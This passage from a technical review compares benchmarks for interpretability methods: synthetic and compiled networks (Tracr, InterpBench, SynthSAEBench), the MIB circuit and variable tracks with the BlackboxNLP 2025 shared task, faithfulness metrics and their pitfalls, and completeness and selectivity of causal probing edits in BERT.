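Removing part of an ordinary photograph leaves a hole unlike anything in the model's training data. To avoid this, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues start from FunnyBirds, an earlier dataset of artificial birds assembled from beaks, wings and other parts. The training data include birds with missing parts, so a bird without wings is a normal input. They reduce the birds to black-and-white silhouettes, and also turn each outline into a time series by recording how far each point on it lies from the centre. For tabular data, they use three features that each vary in steps of one hundredth, and lower one feature by a single step.

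The table shows how much the methods' scores overlapped with the measured importance, where 1 is a perfect match. RISE hides random parts of the input many times and averages the effects.

| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | not tested | 0.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.38 | not tested | 0.64 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
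| RISE | 0.34 | 0.52 | not tested |

The gradient scores almost perfectly on tables, as expected, because the ground truth there is the effect of a very small change, lowering a feature by a hundredth of its range. The test therefore suits the gradient, much as each of Han and colleagues' tests suited some methods. On silhouettes, even the choice of score changes the ranking. LIME has the lowest overlap but comes first, with 0.93, on a measure of how well a method separates important pixels from randomly chosen ones. The gradient gets 0.50 on that measure, which is chance level. LIME used an algorithm that divides the image into patches, which helped it separate the bird from the background, but it still didn't assign importance to the right parts of the bird.

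### Transformers compiled from a program

With synthetic data, the researcher still doesn't know how the network arrives at its output. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) removes this uncertainty with a compiler that turns a program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network used for language models. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations resemble those of a transformer. One type of operation changes the value at each position separately and becomes an MLP, a block that also works position by position. The other averages values from selected positions and becomes an attention head.

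One of their programs computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". Given "xacx", it first marks each x, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1. It then averages the marks up to each position, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr compiles such a program in six steps:

1. Draw a graph of the program's operations and what each depends on.
2. List the values that each operation can produce.
3. Translate each operation into an MLP or attention block, using a library of hand-built parts.
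4. Assign the blocks to layers, so that each comes after the blocks it needs.
5. Give every variable its own directions in the activations.
6. Write out the weight matrices.

The compiled network for this program has 14 numbers at each position. Twelve encode the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction. If a method reports that some other part of the network computes the fraction, the method is wrong.

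Such a network is very different from a trained one. Most of its weights are zero, and no two variables share a direction. Trained networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features' directions overlap, which is called superposition. Lindner and colleagues tried to produce superposition by training a matrix that compresses the activations into fewer dimensions, with a penalty whenever a layer's output differed from the original. The fraction program fitted into 6 dimensions instead of 14 without performing worse.

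Compression was less faithful for a program that sorts numbers. The compressed network still sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original ones. The original used a separate slot for each position a token might move to, while the compressed network apparently stored the position as a single number. That method works for sorting, but it isn't the one Lindner and colleagues wrote, so even this limited training had made their program an inaccurate description of the network.

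### Transformers trained to implement a circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) try to produce networks with ordinary-looking weights and a known circuit. Their benchmark contains 86 small transformers. For 85 of them, the known circuit comes from a Tracr program, such as one that removes repeated tokens or detects spam keywords. For the last, it is a simplified version of the circuit that Wang and colleagues found for the store sentence.

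The training builds on the swaps that Geiger and colleagues use to test a claimed algorithm, but here the researchers make the swaps while the network is still learning and penalise any mismatch. They first create a new transformer with up to four attention heads per layer, which is more than the plan needs. They assign each head in the plan to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new network, and each MLP to the MLP in that layer. The remaining heads are supposed to do nothing for the task. Training then repeats these steps:

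1. Draw two inputs, a base b and a source s.
2. Pick a component of the plan. Run both the plan and the new network on b, but give this component the value it would have on s. Adjust the network's weights to bring the two outputs closer.
3. Pick a component of the new network that has no role in the plan. Run the network on b with this component's value from s. Adjust the weights so that the output remains the correct answer for b.
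4. Run the network on b without any swap, and adjust the weights to make its answer correct.

Each of the 16 networks used in the main tests was trained until it passed every swap on held-out inputs, whether or not the swapped component was in the plan. Training usually took one to eight hours on one graphics processor.

A small example shows why step 3, the new part, matters. Suppose the plan is to compute 3x + 2 in one component. A network could do this in the right place but also have two spare components that compute x and −x, and add all three outputs together. The spare components cancel, so the answer is always right, and swapping the main component also gives the right result. But if b is 1 and s is 5, swapping only the first spare component changes the output from 5 to 9. A method that correctly reported this component as part of the circuit would lose points. Gupta and colleagues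 found that networks trained without step 3 have components outside the plan that affect the output.

For most of the later networks, they changed step 3 to swap about half of the spare components at once, chosen at random. Otherwise a spare component could learn to take over whenever another one changed, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do.

The networks resemble ordinary ones in some respects. On one task, the distribution of weights in an MLP diverged from that of a normally trained network by 0.16, compared with 6.87 for the Tracr network. Gupta and colleagues also removed the components that a circuit-discovery method rejected at many thresholds, and recorded the accuracy each time. These accuracies correlated with those of normally trained networks at 0.80, compared with 0.57 for Tracr networks.

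The circuits in these networks are less certain than those in compiled networks. When the researchers swapped in activations from other inputs, or replaced a component's activations with their average, components outside the circuit had almost no effect. When they replaced the activations with zeros, some had large effects. In the worst network, which compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, zeroing the median component outside the circuit changed 75% of the outputs. Step 3 allows this because swapping the activations of a component that always adds the same amount changes nothing, even if the rest of the network depends on that amount. Gupta and colleagues accept that the circuits may not be entirely correct, but point out that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

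### How circuit-discovery methods scored

Gupta and colleagues ran five circuit-discovery methods on the 16 main networks. Each method ranks or selects connections, and its score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that it ranks a random connection from the true circuit above a random one from outside it. They compared the other methods with ACDC, which works backwards from the output and removes connections whose patching makes little difference. The last column gives the chance that ACDC's score on a random network is higher than the other method's score on a random network, so 0.5 means no advantage.

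| Method | How it works | p-value against ACDC | Chance that ACDC scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork probing | Learns which components to keep | 0.0004 | 0.74 |
| Edgewise subnetwork probing | Learns which connections to keep | 0.028 | 0.54 |
| Edge attribution patching (EAP) | Estimates patching effects from gradients | 0.00006 | 0.91 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | Averages gradients before estimating | 0.099 | 0.56 |

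ACDC clearly beat plain subnetwork probing, although the two had performed about equally in an earlier comparison that relied mostly on circuits people had found by hand. A benchmark with known circuits can apparently separate methods that other tests can't. The results for edgewise probing and EAP with integrated gradients are less clear. ACDC's advantage over edgewise probing is statistically significant by the usual threshold, but its slightly larger advantage over EAP with integrated gradients is not. Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP with integrated gradients is as good as ACDC on these tasks, but a test on only 16 networks could miss a real difference. ACDC also did worse than every method except plain EAP on one network, which checks whether words have an odd or even number of letters, and nobody has explained why.

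Plain EAP may have done badly for a reason specific to the benchmark. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in the trained networks, possibly because training had continued until the networks passed every swap. EAP estimates effects from gradients, so this would hurt its performance, and it might do better on a network trained normally. But EAP also has known weaknesses elsewhere, so the benchmark alone can't explain its score.

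GPT-2 small would have been a worse source of known answers. Gupta and colleagues measured how often swapping a component changed that model's answer to sentences like the one about the store. Some components outside the published circuit had larger effects than some inside it.

### Synthetic activations for sparse autoencoders

The InterpBench networks each perform a single task and have too few features to test a sparse autoencoder properly. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates activations without a network, from 16,384 features with known directions. Each activation has 768 dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. On average, a feature's cosine similarity with its closest neighbour is about 0.15.

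To generate an activation, they first decide which features fire. They draw a random number gᵢ for each feature from a bell curve, with some correlation between features, and feature i fires if

gᵢ > Φ⁻¹(1 − pᵢ),

where pᵢ is how often the feature should fire and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a point on the bell curve. The base rates are very uneven, like the frequencies of words. The most common feature has a rate of 40%, so its number only has to exceed 0.25. The rarest has a rate of 0.05% and needs more than 3.29.

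Each feature that fires gets a random strength, on average between 4 and 5. Then the hierarchy applies. About two thirds of the features, 10,880 of them, belong to 128 trees, in which each feature can have four children. A child can fire only if its parent does, much as an activation can't represent a golden retriever without representing a dog. Only one child of the same parent can fire at a time, and a child's strength rises and falls with its parent's. The final activation is

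a = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + c₁₆₃₈₄d₁₆₃₈₄ + b,

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, cᵢ is its strength (zero if it doesn't fire) and b is a constant. About 34 features are active at once.

An SAE sees only the activations. In the standard test it has 4,096 dictionary entries, a quarter of the number of features, and trains on 200 million activations. Two scores then measure how well it recovered the features. The first pairs entries with features one to one, choosing the pairs that make the total similarity as large as possible, and takes the average:

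MCC = (sum of |cosine similarity| over the pairs) / (number of pairs).

The second, F1, measures whether an entry is active at the right times. It treats each entry as a detector of the feature whose direction is closest:

F1 = 2 × (times both fire) / (times the entry fires + times the feature fires).

Suppose there are three true features, at right angles to each other, and an SAE has learned three entries with these cosine similarities:

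| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Entry B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Entry C | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The best pairing is A with 1, B with 2 and C with 3, so the MCC is (1 + 0.8 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.8. For F1, both B and C count as detectors of feature 2, because it is the closest feature to each. If A fires exactly when feature 1 does, its F1 is 1. Suppose feature 2 fires on 20 activations. B fires on 25, including 18 of those 20, so its F1 is 36/45 = 0.8. C fires on 20, including 10 of them, so its F1 is 20/40 = 0.5. The average is about 0.77. No entry detects feature 3, and F1 does not directly penalize this. Similarly, the full benchmark has only 4,096 entries, so at least 12,288 of the features have no partner in the MCC, and missing them does not lower the score.

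Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared five SAE designs, each with five random starting points at every setting. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1, despite relatively poor reconstruction. In this design, the first 128 entries, the first 512 and the first 2,048 must each rebuild the activation as well as they can without the rest. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose entries one at a time and subtract each from what remains, reconstructed the activations best but recovered the features poorly. JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for activity, and BatchTopK, which keeps the strongest entries across a batch of activations, performed similarly and fell between Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit. The oldest design, which penalises the total strength of the active entries, generally did poorly.

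Researchers had already seen much of this in SAEs trained on language models: the contrasting results of the Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit designs, and the near-tie between JumpReLU and BatchTopK. The synthetic test also reproduced a trade-off in which allowing more active entries detects more of a feature's firings but adds false positives.

It also reproduced a second known failure, that SAEs are worse detectors than probes. The best SAEs reached an F1 of about 0.88, while linear probes trained on the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974. One would expect the probes to do better, since they learned from labels and had a threshold tuned for each feature, but their score does show that a linear method could find the information.

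Because the true features were known, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could also investigate why a design can reconstruct activations well without recovering the features. They reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256, which makes the features overlap more. Most designs then reconstructed the activations less well, but Matching Pursuit reconstructed them better while its MCC and F1 fell. It apparently used the accidental overlaps between directions to lower its error without learning the directions themselves. On a language model, researchers would have seen only the improvement in reconstruction.

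The ranking mostly held when the correlations, firing rates and depth of the hierarchy varied. In one odd exception, the oldest design had the best MCC when the strength of each feature varied widely from one firing to the next.

### Whether the results carry over

The main objection to all of these tests is that a planted mechanism may not resemble what ordinary training produces, so a high score need not carry over to a language model. An InterpBench network does one small task, while a language model uses the same components for a great many. SynthSAEBench has far more features, but it assumes that each is a single straight direction, and some features of language models seem to be circular. Nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they correlate, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had to guess. They also acknowledge that real networks may have properties that nobody has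 thought to include. Researchers can train a hidden habit into a full language model, which is more realistic, but then they know the habit and not the mechanism behind it.

The usual reply is that failure in an easy case is still informative. Lindner and colleagues call evaluation on compiled models a "minimum bar", and Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that can't find the circuit in their small networks won't give faithful results in the most advanced language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso make the most specific version of the argument. SAEs fall short on SynthSAEBench even though its features are straight directions, so the common suggestion that language models' features may not be straight directions can't fully explain why SAEs fail on those models.

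This reply holds only if the planted case is easier in every way that matters, and it may not be. The small gradients in InterpBench could make a circuit harder to find than it would be in an ordinary network. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose how much their features overlap to match a billion features in Gemma 2 2B, a small model. They calculate that this is considerably more overlap than trillions of features would have in a modern language model, which has many more dimensions. A failure under these conditions is a good reason to suspect a method, but researchers still have to check that the benchmark didn't cause it.

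The matches with earlier SAE results are evidence that SynthSAEBench results carry over to language models to some extent. The evidence would be stronger if the synthetic results had come first and experiments on language models had then confirmed them. The benchmark's new finding about Matching Pursuit could be at least partly tested this way.

The realism problem also limits how people can use the scores. Developers of language models can often try things without knowing why they work, because a model that answers more unseen exam questions correctly is usually a better model. Interpretability benchmarks are harder to use this way. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that a network learns the intended algorithm, and a network forced to learn it may not resemble an ordinary one. A method can therefore score higher by adapting to the peculiarities of forced networks. For instance, correcting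 for tiny gradients would probably improve EAP's score on InterpBench, but the correction might be useless on any other model.

There is still a good case for building such benchmarks. A planted answer replaces many possible doubts about an explanation with the question of whether the network is realistic enough, and builders can make it more realistic. But a method that scores higher still needs controls and tests on ordinary models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest developing SAE designs on synthetic activations, where a training run takes 15 to 20 minutes, and then trying the promising ones on language models.

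## Intervention tests on ordinary language models

Researchers can test an explanation of an ordinarily trained model by intervening on the model, though they have no planted answer to check the explanation against. If a circuit carries out a task, the model should still do the task when researchers disrupt everything outside the circuit. If a direction represents a variable, changing the activations along it should change the model's answer to match.

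*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which is based on these two predictions. Its circuit track tests methods for finding the parts of a model that matter most for a task. Its variable track tests methods for finding where a model keeps a particular intermediate value, such as the carried 1 in an addition. The shared tasks are the store sentence, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. Researchers had already studied the first two heavily, and Mueller and colleagues added the other two because those were less studied.

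The ordinary models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The benchmark uses a model for a task only if the model answers at least 75% of the questions correctly. The fifth model is an InterpBench network with a planted circuit, so the circuit track has one case where the correct circuit is known.

### Scoring a circuit

Each prompt has a fixed partner with a different answer, such as a version of the store sentence in which Mary gives the drink. To score a circuit, the benchmark runs the model on the original prompt but overwrites every signal outside the circuit with its value from the partner. The score m is the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the partner's answer. Faithfulness then places the circuit on a scale between an empty circuit, for which everything is overwritten, and the full model:

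faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty)).

If the full model scores 4, the empty circuit 1 and the circuit 3.4, faithfulness is 2.4 / 3 = 0.8. Faithfulness can also exceed 1. A circuit that scores 7 has a faithfulness of 6 / 3 = 2, because its output favors the right answer more strongly than the full model's does. This can happen when a circuit leaves out components that lower the score, and GPT-2 small has several such heads.

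A method usually ranks all the connections, so its quality depends on more than one circuit. MIB builds circuits from the top 0.1% of the ranking, the top 0.2%, and so on up to 50%, and summarises their faithfulness f in two ways:

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk,

where k is the proportion of the model in the circuit and runs from 0 to 1. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. CPR suits someone who wants the components that help with the task. CMD suits someone who wants a circuit that behaves like the model, including its mistakes.

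The two can disagree completely. Suppose two methods produce circuits with these values of faithfulness:

| Size of circuit | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Method B | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 1 |

Over this range, A has a CPR of about 0.9 and B about 2.0, so B scores better on CPR. But A scores better on CMD, where lower is better, with 0.005 against B's 1.1. If faithfulness never exceeds 1, CPR and CMD over the whole range add up to 1, so the two measures contain the same information.

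### The 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing language models, opened the benchmark to outside entrants in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track and one team entered two in the variable track. Teams could develop their methods on public data, but the results come from private test sets. For the store sentence, the private prompts used names and objects that were not in the public ones. Entrants uploaded their circuits, and the organisers' leaderboard scored them.

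The table compares two of the entries with four baselines from the original benchmark. EAP and EAP-IG are the gradient-based estimates of patching effects that Gupta and colleagues tested on planted circuits.

| Method | CMD: store, GPT-2 | CMD: store, Qwen | CMD: multiple choice, Qwen | CPR: store, GPT-2 | CPR: store, Qwen | CPR: multiple choice, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP, averages as replacements | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
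| EAP, partner prompt | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| EAP-IG on inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| EAP-IG on activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.82 | 1.63 | 0.77 |
| Hybrid ensemble (entry) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |
| Stable edges (entry) | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 |

Mondorf and colleagues' hybrid ensemble did best on CPR. It averages the scores that four methods give each connection, or edge. Three are versions of EAP, and the fourth learns which edges to keep, starting from one of the EAP rankings. Nikankin and colleagues' entry did especially well on CMD. They noticed that an edge can help with the task in one sample of the data and hurt in another, so they recomputed the scores on many resamples and dropped edges whose scores kept changing sign. They also controlled the share of helpful edges in the circuit and chose the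 final set by integer programming instead of taking the highest-scoring edges.

The ensemble's gain over the best baseline on GPT-2 is smaller than it looks in the table, because patching every edge exactly, without gradients, already achieved a CPR of 2.30. CMD scores had hardly any room to improve, and entries beat the best baseline on three of the nine combinations of task and model they attempted, each time by 0.01.

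Some results were poor, although Arad and colleagues write that all the submissions performed especially well. An entry that scored whole paths through the network had a CMD of 0.02 on the store sentence in GPT-2 but 0.57 in Qwen, not far from the 0.72 of a random ranking. Nikankin and colleagues' method had a CMD of 0.45 on multiple choice in Llama, where plain EAP had 0.09. Many cells in the results table are empty because teams didn't submit circuits for the larger models, so nobody can say which entry was best overall.

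If both scores described the same circuits, a CMD of 0.03 would put CPR between 0.97 and 1.03. But in the table, EAP-IG on inputs has a CMD of 0.03 and a CPR of 1.85 on the same task and model, so the two scores must describe different circuits. Presumably the circuits for CPR keep only edges that help the right answer, while those for CMD also keep edges that hurt it. A single circuit may therefore not achieve both of a method's good scores.

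The planted circuit gives a partial check on these rankings. Methods were scored on it by the area under the ROC curve, and a random ranking got 0.44. EAP-IG on activations did best, with 0.81. EAP-IG on inputs got 0.71, slightly behind the two versions of plain EAP, at 0.73 and 0.78, though on the ordinary models EAP with averages was usually much worse than EAP-IG on inputs. One network isn't enough to settle which test is more trustworthy, but a low CMD evidently doesn't guarantee that a method finds the planted edges.

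### The leaderboard in 2026

The leaderboard stayed open after the shared task, and by September 2026 it had a clear leader. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, report an average CPR of 5.6 for their method, MAttr, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. MAttr gives each component a score and improves the scores by gradient descent. Each training step works as follows:

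1. Pick a circuit size k at random.
2. Turn the scores into a soft mask that adds up to k, so that high-scoring components keep most of their own signal and the others receive mostly the partner's.
3. Run the model and measure its preference for the original answer.
4. Adjust the scores to make that preference stronger.

Because the circuit size changes at every step, MAttr learns one ranking that has to work for both small and large circuits. Earlier methods that learned masks needed a new training run for each size.

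MIB also calculates faithfulness from the preference in step 3, so MAttr trains directly on the benchmark's measure. An average CPR of 5.6 means that the preference for the right answer is several times as strong in its circuits as in the full models. The average CMD for the same circuits can't be below 4.6. This is a success if the aim is to find components that help, but the circuits describe the whole model's behavior poorly.

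Arora and colleagues themselves criticise CPR because very high faithfulness at some sizes can hide low faithfulness at others. CPR also depends mostly on large circuits, since those with 50% to 100% of the model make up half the area, while those below 5% make up a twentieth. A random ranking gets about 0.25 merely because faithfulness rises from 0 to 1 as circuits grow from 50% to 100% of the model. They propose compactness, which measures how often the circuit still favours the right answer and spaces the sizes logarithmically, so that going from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as going from 10% to 100%. By this measure, MAttr loses most of its lead and is either ahead of integrated gradients or close behind, depending on the type of component.

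*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) introduces a rival method and compares it with MAttr on all twelve combinations of model and task. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly from overshooting 1. The new method did better on CMD, where lower is better, averaging about 0.24 against 0.92 for MAttr, as calculated from the published sums. For comparison, random rankings scored around 0.7 in the shared task, though they ranked edges, while MAttr's circuits consist of whole components. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also uses CMD, and reports that a modified gradient method called RelP came first on three of five Llama tasks and second on the other two. All three papers use MIB, but a claim to be best on it means little unless the measure is specified.

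The BlackboxNLP (2026) call for papers announced a special track on reproducibility and reliability, with a Reproducibility Challenge whose submissions were due on 30 July.

### When the score prefers the worse circuit

CPR and CMD both rest on the assumption that better circuits score better on faithfulness. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. Researchers isolate a circuit by overwriting the signals outside it, but components inside the circuit still read some of those signals, so they then run under conditions that may never occur in normal use. Geng and colleagues call this change in conditions context distortion. Suppose a component multiplies its input by an outside signal that is always 1. If a researcher sets the outside signals to zero, the component outputs zero and its circuit seems to do nothing. A cruder circuit that doesn't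 need the signal would then score better.

They compared pairs of circuits of exactly the same size. To measure faithfulness, they checked how close each circuit's output probabilities were to the full model's on 100 prompts. To measure behaviour, they counted how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model on 100 other prompts. They call a pair misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score has the worse behaviour score. The behaviour test always used ordinary resampling, which replaces signals from outside the circuit with their values on other prompts. For faithfulness, they also tried replacing these signals with averages or zeros.

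For the first experiment, Geng and colleagues used circuits from earlier research instead of running a discovery method. They swapped some of each circuit's connections or heads for others from outside it. One circuit was for Greater-Than, a task in which GPT-2 small has to complete a span of years with a later year than the first. For this task they counted any valid later year as correct, without requiring exact agreement with the model. With resampled replacements, faithfulness misranked 4.4% of the pairs of altered circuits. With zeros it misranked 53.4%, and in those pairs the circuit ranked higher was right 25.5 percentage points less often on average than the other. The results with averages depended on the task. Faithfulness misranked 6.2% of pairs on Greater-Than but 24.7% on the store sentence, compared with 19.5% there with zeros.

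They then compared circuits found by four discovery methods, pairing each circuit only with others from the same method. The table gives the results under ordinary resampling on four tasks in conventionally trained models.

| Method | Pairs misranked | Average loss in behaviour when misranked |
|---|---|---|
| Edgewise subnetwork probing | 13.2% | 2.0 points |
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points |
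| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points |

Although the percentages are high, the losses are small. On the store sentence, each circuit was run on 100 test prompts with each of three sets of replacement signals, so one percentage point is three answers out of 300. EAP-IG had the most misranked pairs, perhaps partly because its circuits scored so similarly. They averaged 98% agreement on the store sentence and 99.7% correct on Greater-Than, which left little room for differences between them.

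These results are the most relevant to MIB, which also replaces outside signals with values from other prompts, although it chooses those prompts more carefully. They are a reason to distrust differences of 0.01 in CMD, but they don't cast much doubt on the large gap between EAP with averages and EAP-IG.

To test whether the replaced signals caused the misrankings, Geng and colleagues selected 100 pairs from the discovery experiments in which the circuits' behaviour differed by at least half a point and the faithfulness ranking was wrong on both sets of prompts. They left the circuits unchanged and restored the full model's own signals on some of the connections outside them, trying up to 50 selections of connections for each pair. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one selection corrected the faithfulness ranking on both sets of prompts. Restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was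 enough in 60 pairs.

Only the outside signals changed, so this is good evidence that they contributed to the wrong rankings. But a search with 50 attempts has many chances to succeed, and it would help to know how often the same search could overturn a correct ranking. Geng and colleagues also acknowledge that the restored signals may give a circuit information it couldn't compute itself, so restoring them is a way to diagnose the problem, not a better way to score circuits.

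The main limit of Geng and colleagues' yardstick is that it is also an intervention test, since it measures a circuit's behaviour by replacing the signals outside it. Under ordinary resampling, the two scores being compared use the same kind of replacement and differ only in the prompts and in whether they compare probabilities or answers. The figures of 13.2% to 24.4% therefore show that two reasonable scores often disagree about similar circuits, but, as Geng and colleagues accept, they don't show which circuit is closer to the model's mechanism. By their yardstick, even the published circuit for completing Python documentation agreed with its model only 34% of the time, and several discovery methods found circuits that did better. Either the published explanation is poor or the test is too harsh, and the test results can't distinguish between these possibilities.

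Even a circuit with a perfect score would still need explaining. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that MIB and similar benchmarks only test whether a method can locate a circuit, and that little work has been done to benchmark explanations of what the circuit's components do. The paper proposes a benchmark for these explanations, based on InterpBench.

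### Finding a variable

In MIB's variable track, a method has to locate a value that has a stated role in an algorithm. The track tests this with the swaps from Geiger and colleagues' causal abstraction. For example, the sum 12 + 25 has no carry, and 17 + 25 has one. With the second sum's carry put into the first, the ordinary addition algorithm gives 47 instead of 37. If a method has found where the model stores the carry, replacing that part of the first sum's activation with the same part of the second's should make the model answer 47 as well. The score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that give the predicted answer.

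To compare different methods in the same way, MIB requires each to supply an encoder and a decoder, as in Bhalla and colleagues' scheme, and a list of the features that hold the variable. The benchmark encodes the activations from both prompts, swaps the listed features, decodes the result and runs the rest of the model. When the features are plain neurons (here, the individual numbers in an activation), the encoder leaves the activations unchanged. A sparse autoencoder's features are its dictionary entries. In both cases a learned mask selects the features to swap, so a difference in score should mostly come from the features themselves.

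Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the features too. Its encoder rotates the activation by multiplying it by an orthogonal matrix, and the method reserves a few of the rotated coordinates for the variable. Training adjusts the rotation until swapping those coordinates produces the answers the algorithm predicts.

An activation with two numbers shows why rotation can help. Suppose the model stores the carry in the sum of the two numbers and something else in their difference. The activation is (1, 3) for the first prompt and (4, 2) for the second. Replacing the first neuron's value with its value from the second prompt gives (4, 3), which changes the sum from 4 to 7 and the difference from −2 to 1, and neither new value matches either prompt. DAS can rotate the activation so that one coordinate follows the sum and the other follows the difference. It then replaces only the sum, changing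 it from 4 to 6 and leaving the difference at −2, and rotates back to get (2, 4).

For this track, MIB also includes part of RAVEL, an earlier dataset about separating facts about the same thing. This part covers the country, continent and language of cities. When a model reads "Paris", it may store all three facts in the same activation. If a method has isolated the continent, replacing that part of the Paris activation with the same part from Tokyo should make the model place Paris in Asia without changing its answer about the language. Swapping the whole activation would change the other facts too, so it is a useful comparison.

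The table gives scores for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers. The last two rows are the entries in the shared task.

| Method | Continent | Country | Carry | Position of the right choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 | 58 | 54 | 77 |
| Neurons with a mask | 68 | 53 | 47 | 66 |
| SAE features with a mask | 64 | 50 | 38 | 58 |
| Principal components with a mask | 62 | 48 | 37 | 53 |
| Whole activation | 53 | 47 | 35 | 46 |
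| DAS with a simple non-linearity | 84 | 70 | 53 | not entered |
| DAS with a small neural network | 83 | 70 | not entered | 81 |

DAS has an obvious advantage over SAEs, since it learns its features from labelled swaps for the variable being tested. The comparison with plain neurons counts more against SAEs. Arad and colleagues give scores for both in twelve cases, and SAE features never did better than neurons on average over layers. In the single best layer, SAE features were ahead in three cases, all in Gemma and each by one percentage point. Mueller and colleagues also note that SAE scores range from close to the best method to close to the worst.

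DAS doesn't always score highest. For the carry variable in Gemma, it averaged 31%, compared with 33% for neurons and 29% for the whole activation, so none of the methods worked well. High scores in the best layer can also be too easy to get. When the variable was the answer to a multiple-choice question, swapping the whole activation in that layer worked 100% of the time in both Gemma and Llama, presumably because the activation there held little that mattered except the answer.

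The two entries, both by Hirlimann and colleagues, add non-linear steps to DAS during training. In Llama, they scored 8 to 12 points higher than ordinary DAS on RAVEL, but the simpler one did no better than ordinary DAS on the carry. Arad and colleagues warn that a very flexible encoder may be able to find almost any variable, even one the model doesn't have, because the encoder can learn to compute the variable itself. The simpler entry did about as well as the more flexible one on RAVEL, which is mildly reassuring but doesn't rule out the problem. Arad and colleagues call for more controls.

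### Completeness and selectivity in causal probing

These swaps need a second prompt to supply the new value. In causal probing, the researcher instead trains a probe to read a property from the activation, then uses the probe to edit the activation. If the model's answers change, the model was apparently using the property. But this conclusion depends on the edit, which may not fully change the property or may damage something else.

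Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both problems in BERT. BERT had to choose the verb in sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door", where the verb should agree in number with the subject ("boy") rather than the nearer noun ("keys"). The researchers edited BERT's representation of the subject's number and checked the result with separate validation probes trained on different sentences.

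Completeness is how closely the validation probe's reading matches the goal of the edit. If the edit is supposed to make the subject plural and the probe then gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9. Selectivity is 1 minus the change in the other property, as a fraction of the largest change possible. If the probability that the nearer noun is plural falls from 0.8 to 0.6, that is 0.2 out of a possible 0.8, so selectivity is 0.75. Reliability combines the two:

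reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity).

An edit that does nothing is perfectly selective, but its completeness is low, so it can't get a high reliability.

Each method has a setting that controls the strength of the edit. Stronger edits tend to raise completeness but eventually lower selectivity. The table gives each method's results in BERT's last layer at that method's most reliable setting.

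| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Moves the activation across linear probes' boundaries | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Follows the gradient of a non-linear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Follows the gradient of a non-linear probe | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Follows the gradient of a non-linear probe | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
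| INLP | Removes the property | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes the property | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The ranking depends on the layer. The three gradient methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable only in the last three. No method was reliable in every layer, so one chosen for its results in the last layer may be a poor choice for earlier layers.

AlterRep and INLP used the same linear probes, but AlterRep's reliability was 0.83 and INLP's was 0.46. Canby and colleagues suggest that INLP did worse because it tries to remove a property rather than change it. Changing "boy" to "boys" gives a normal sentence, but no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural. A validation probe has therefore not been trained on activations like those that removal tries to produce. The low scores may partly reflect the probe's unreliability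 on unfamiliar activations, which would make this test unfair to removal methods.

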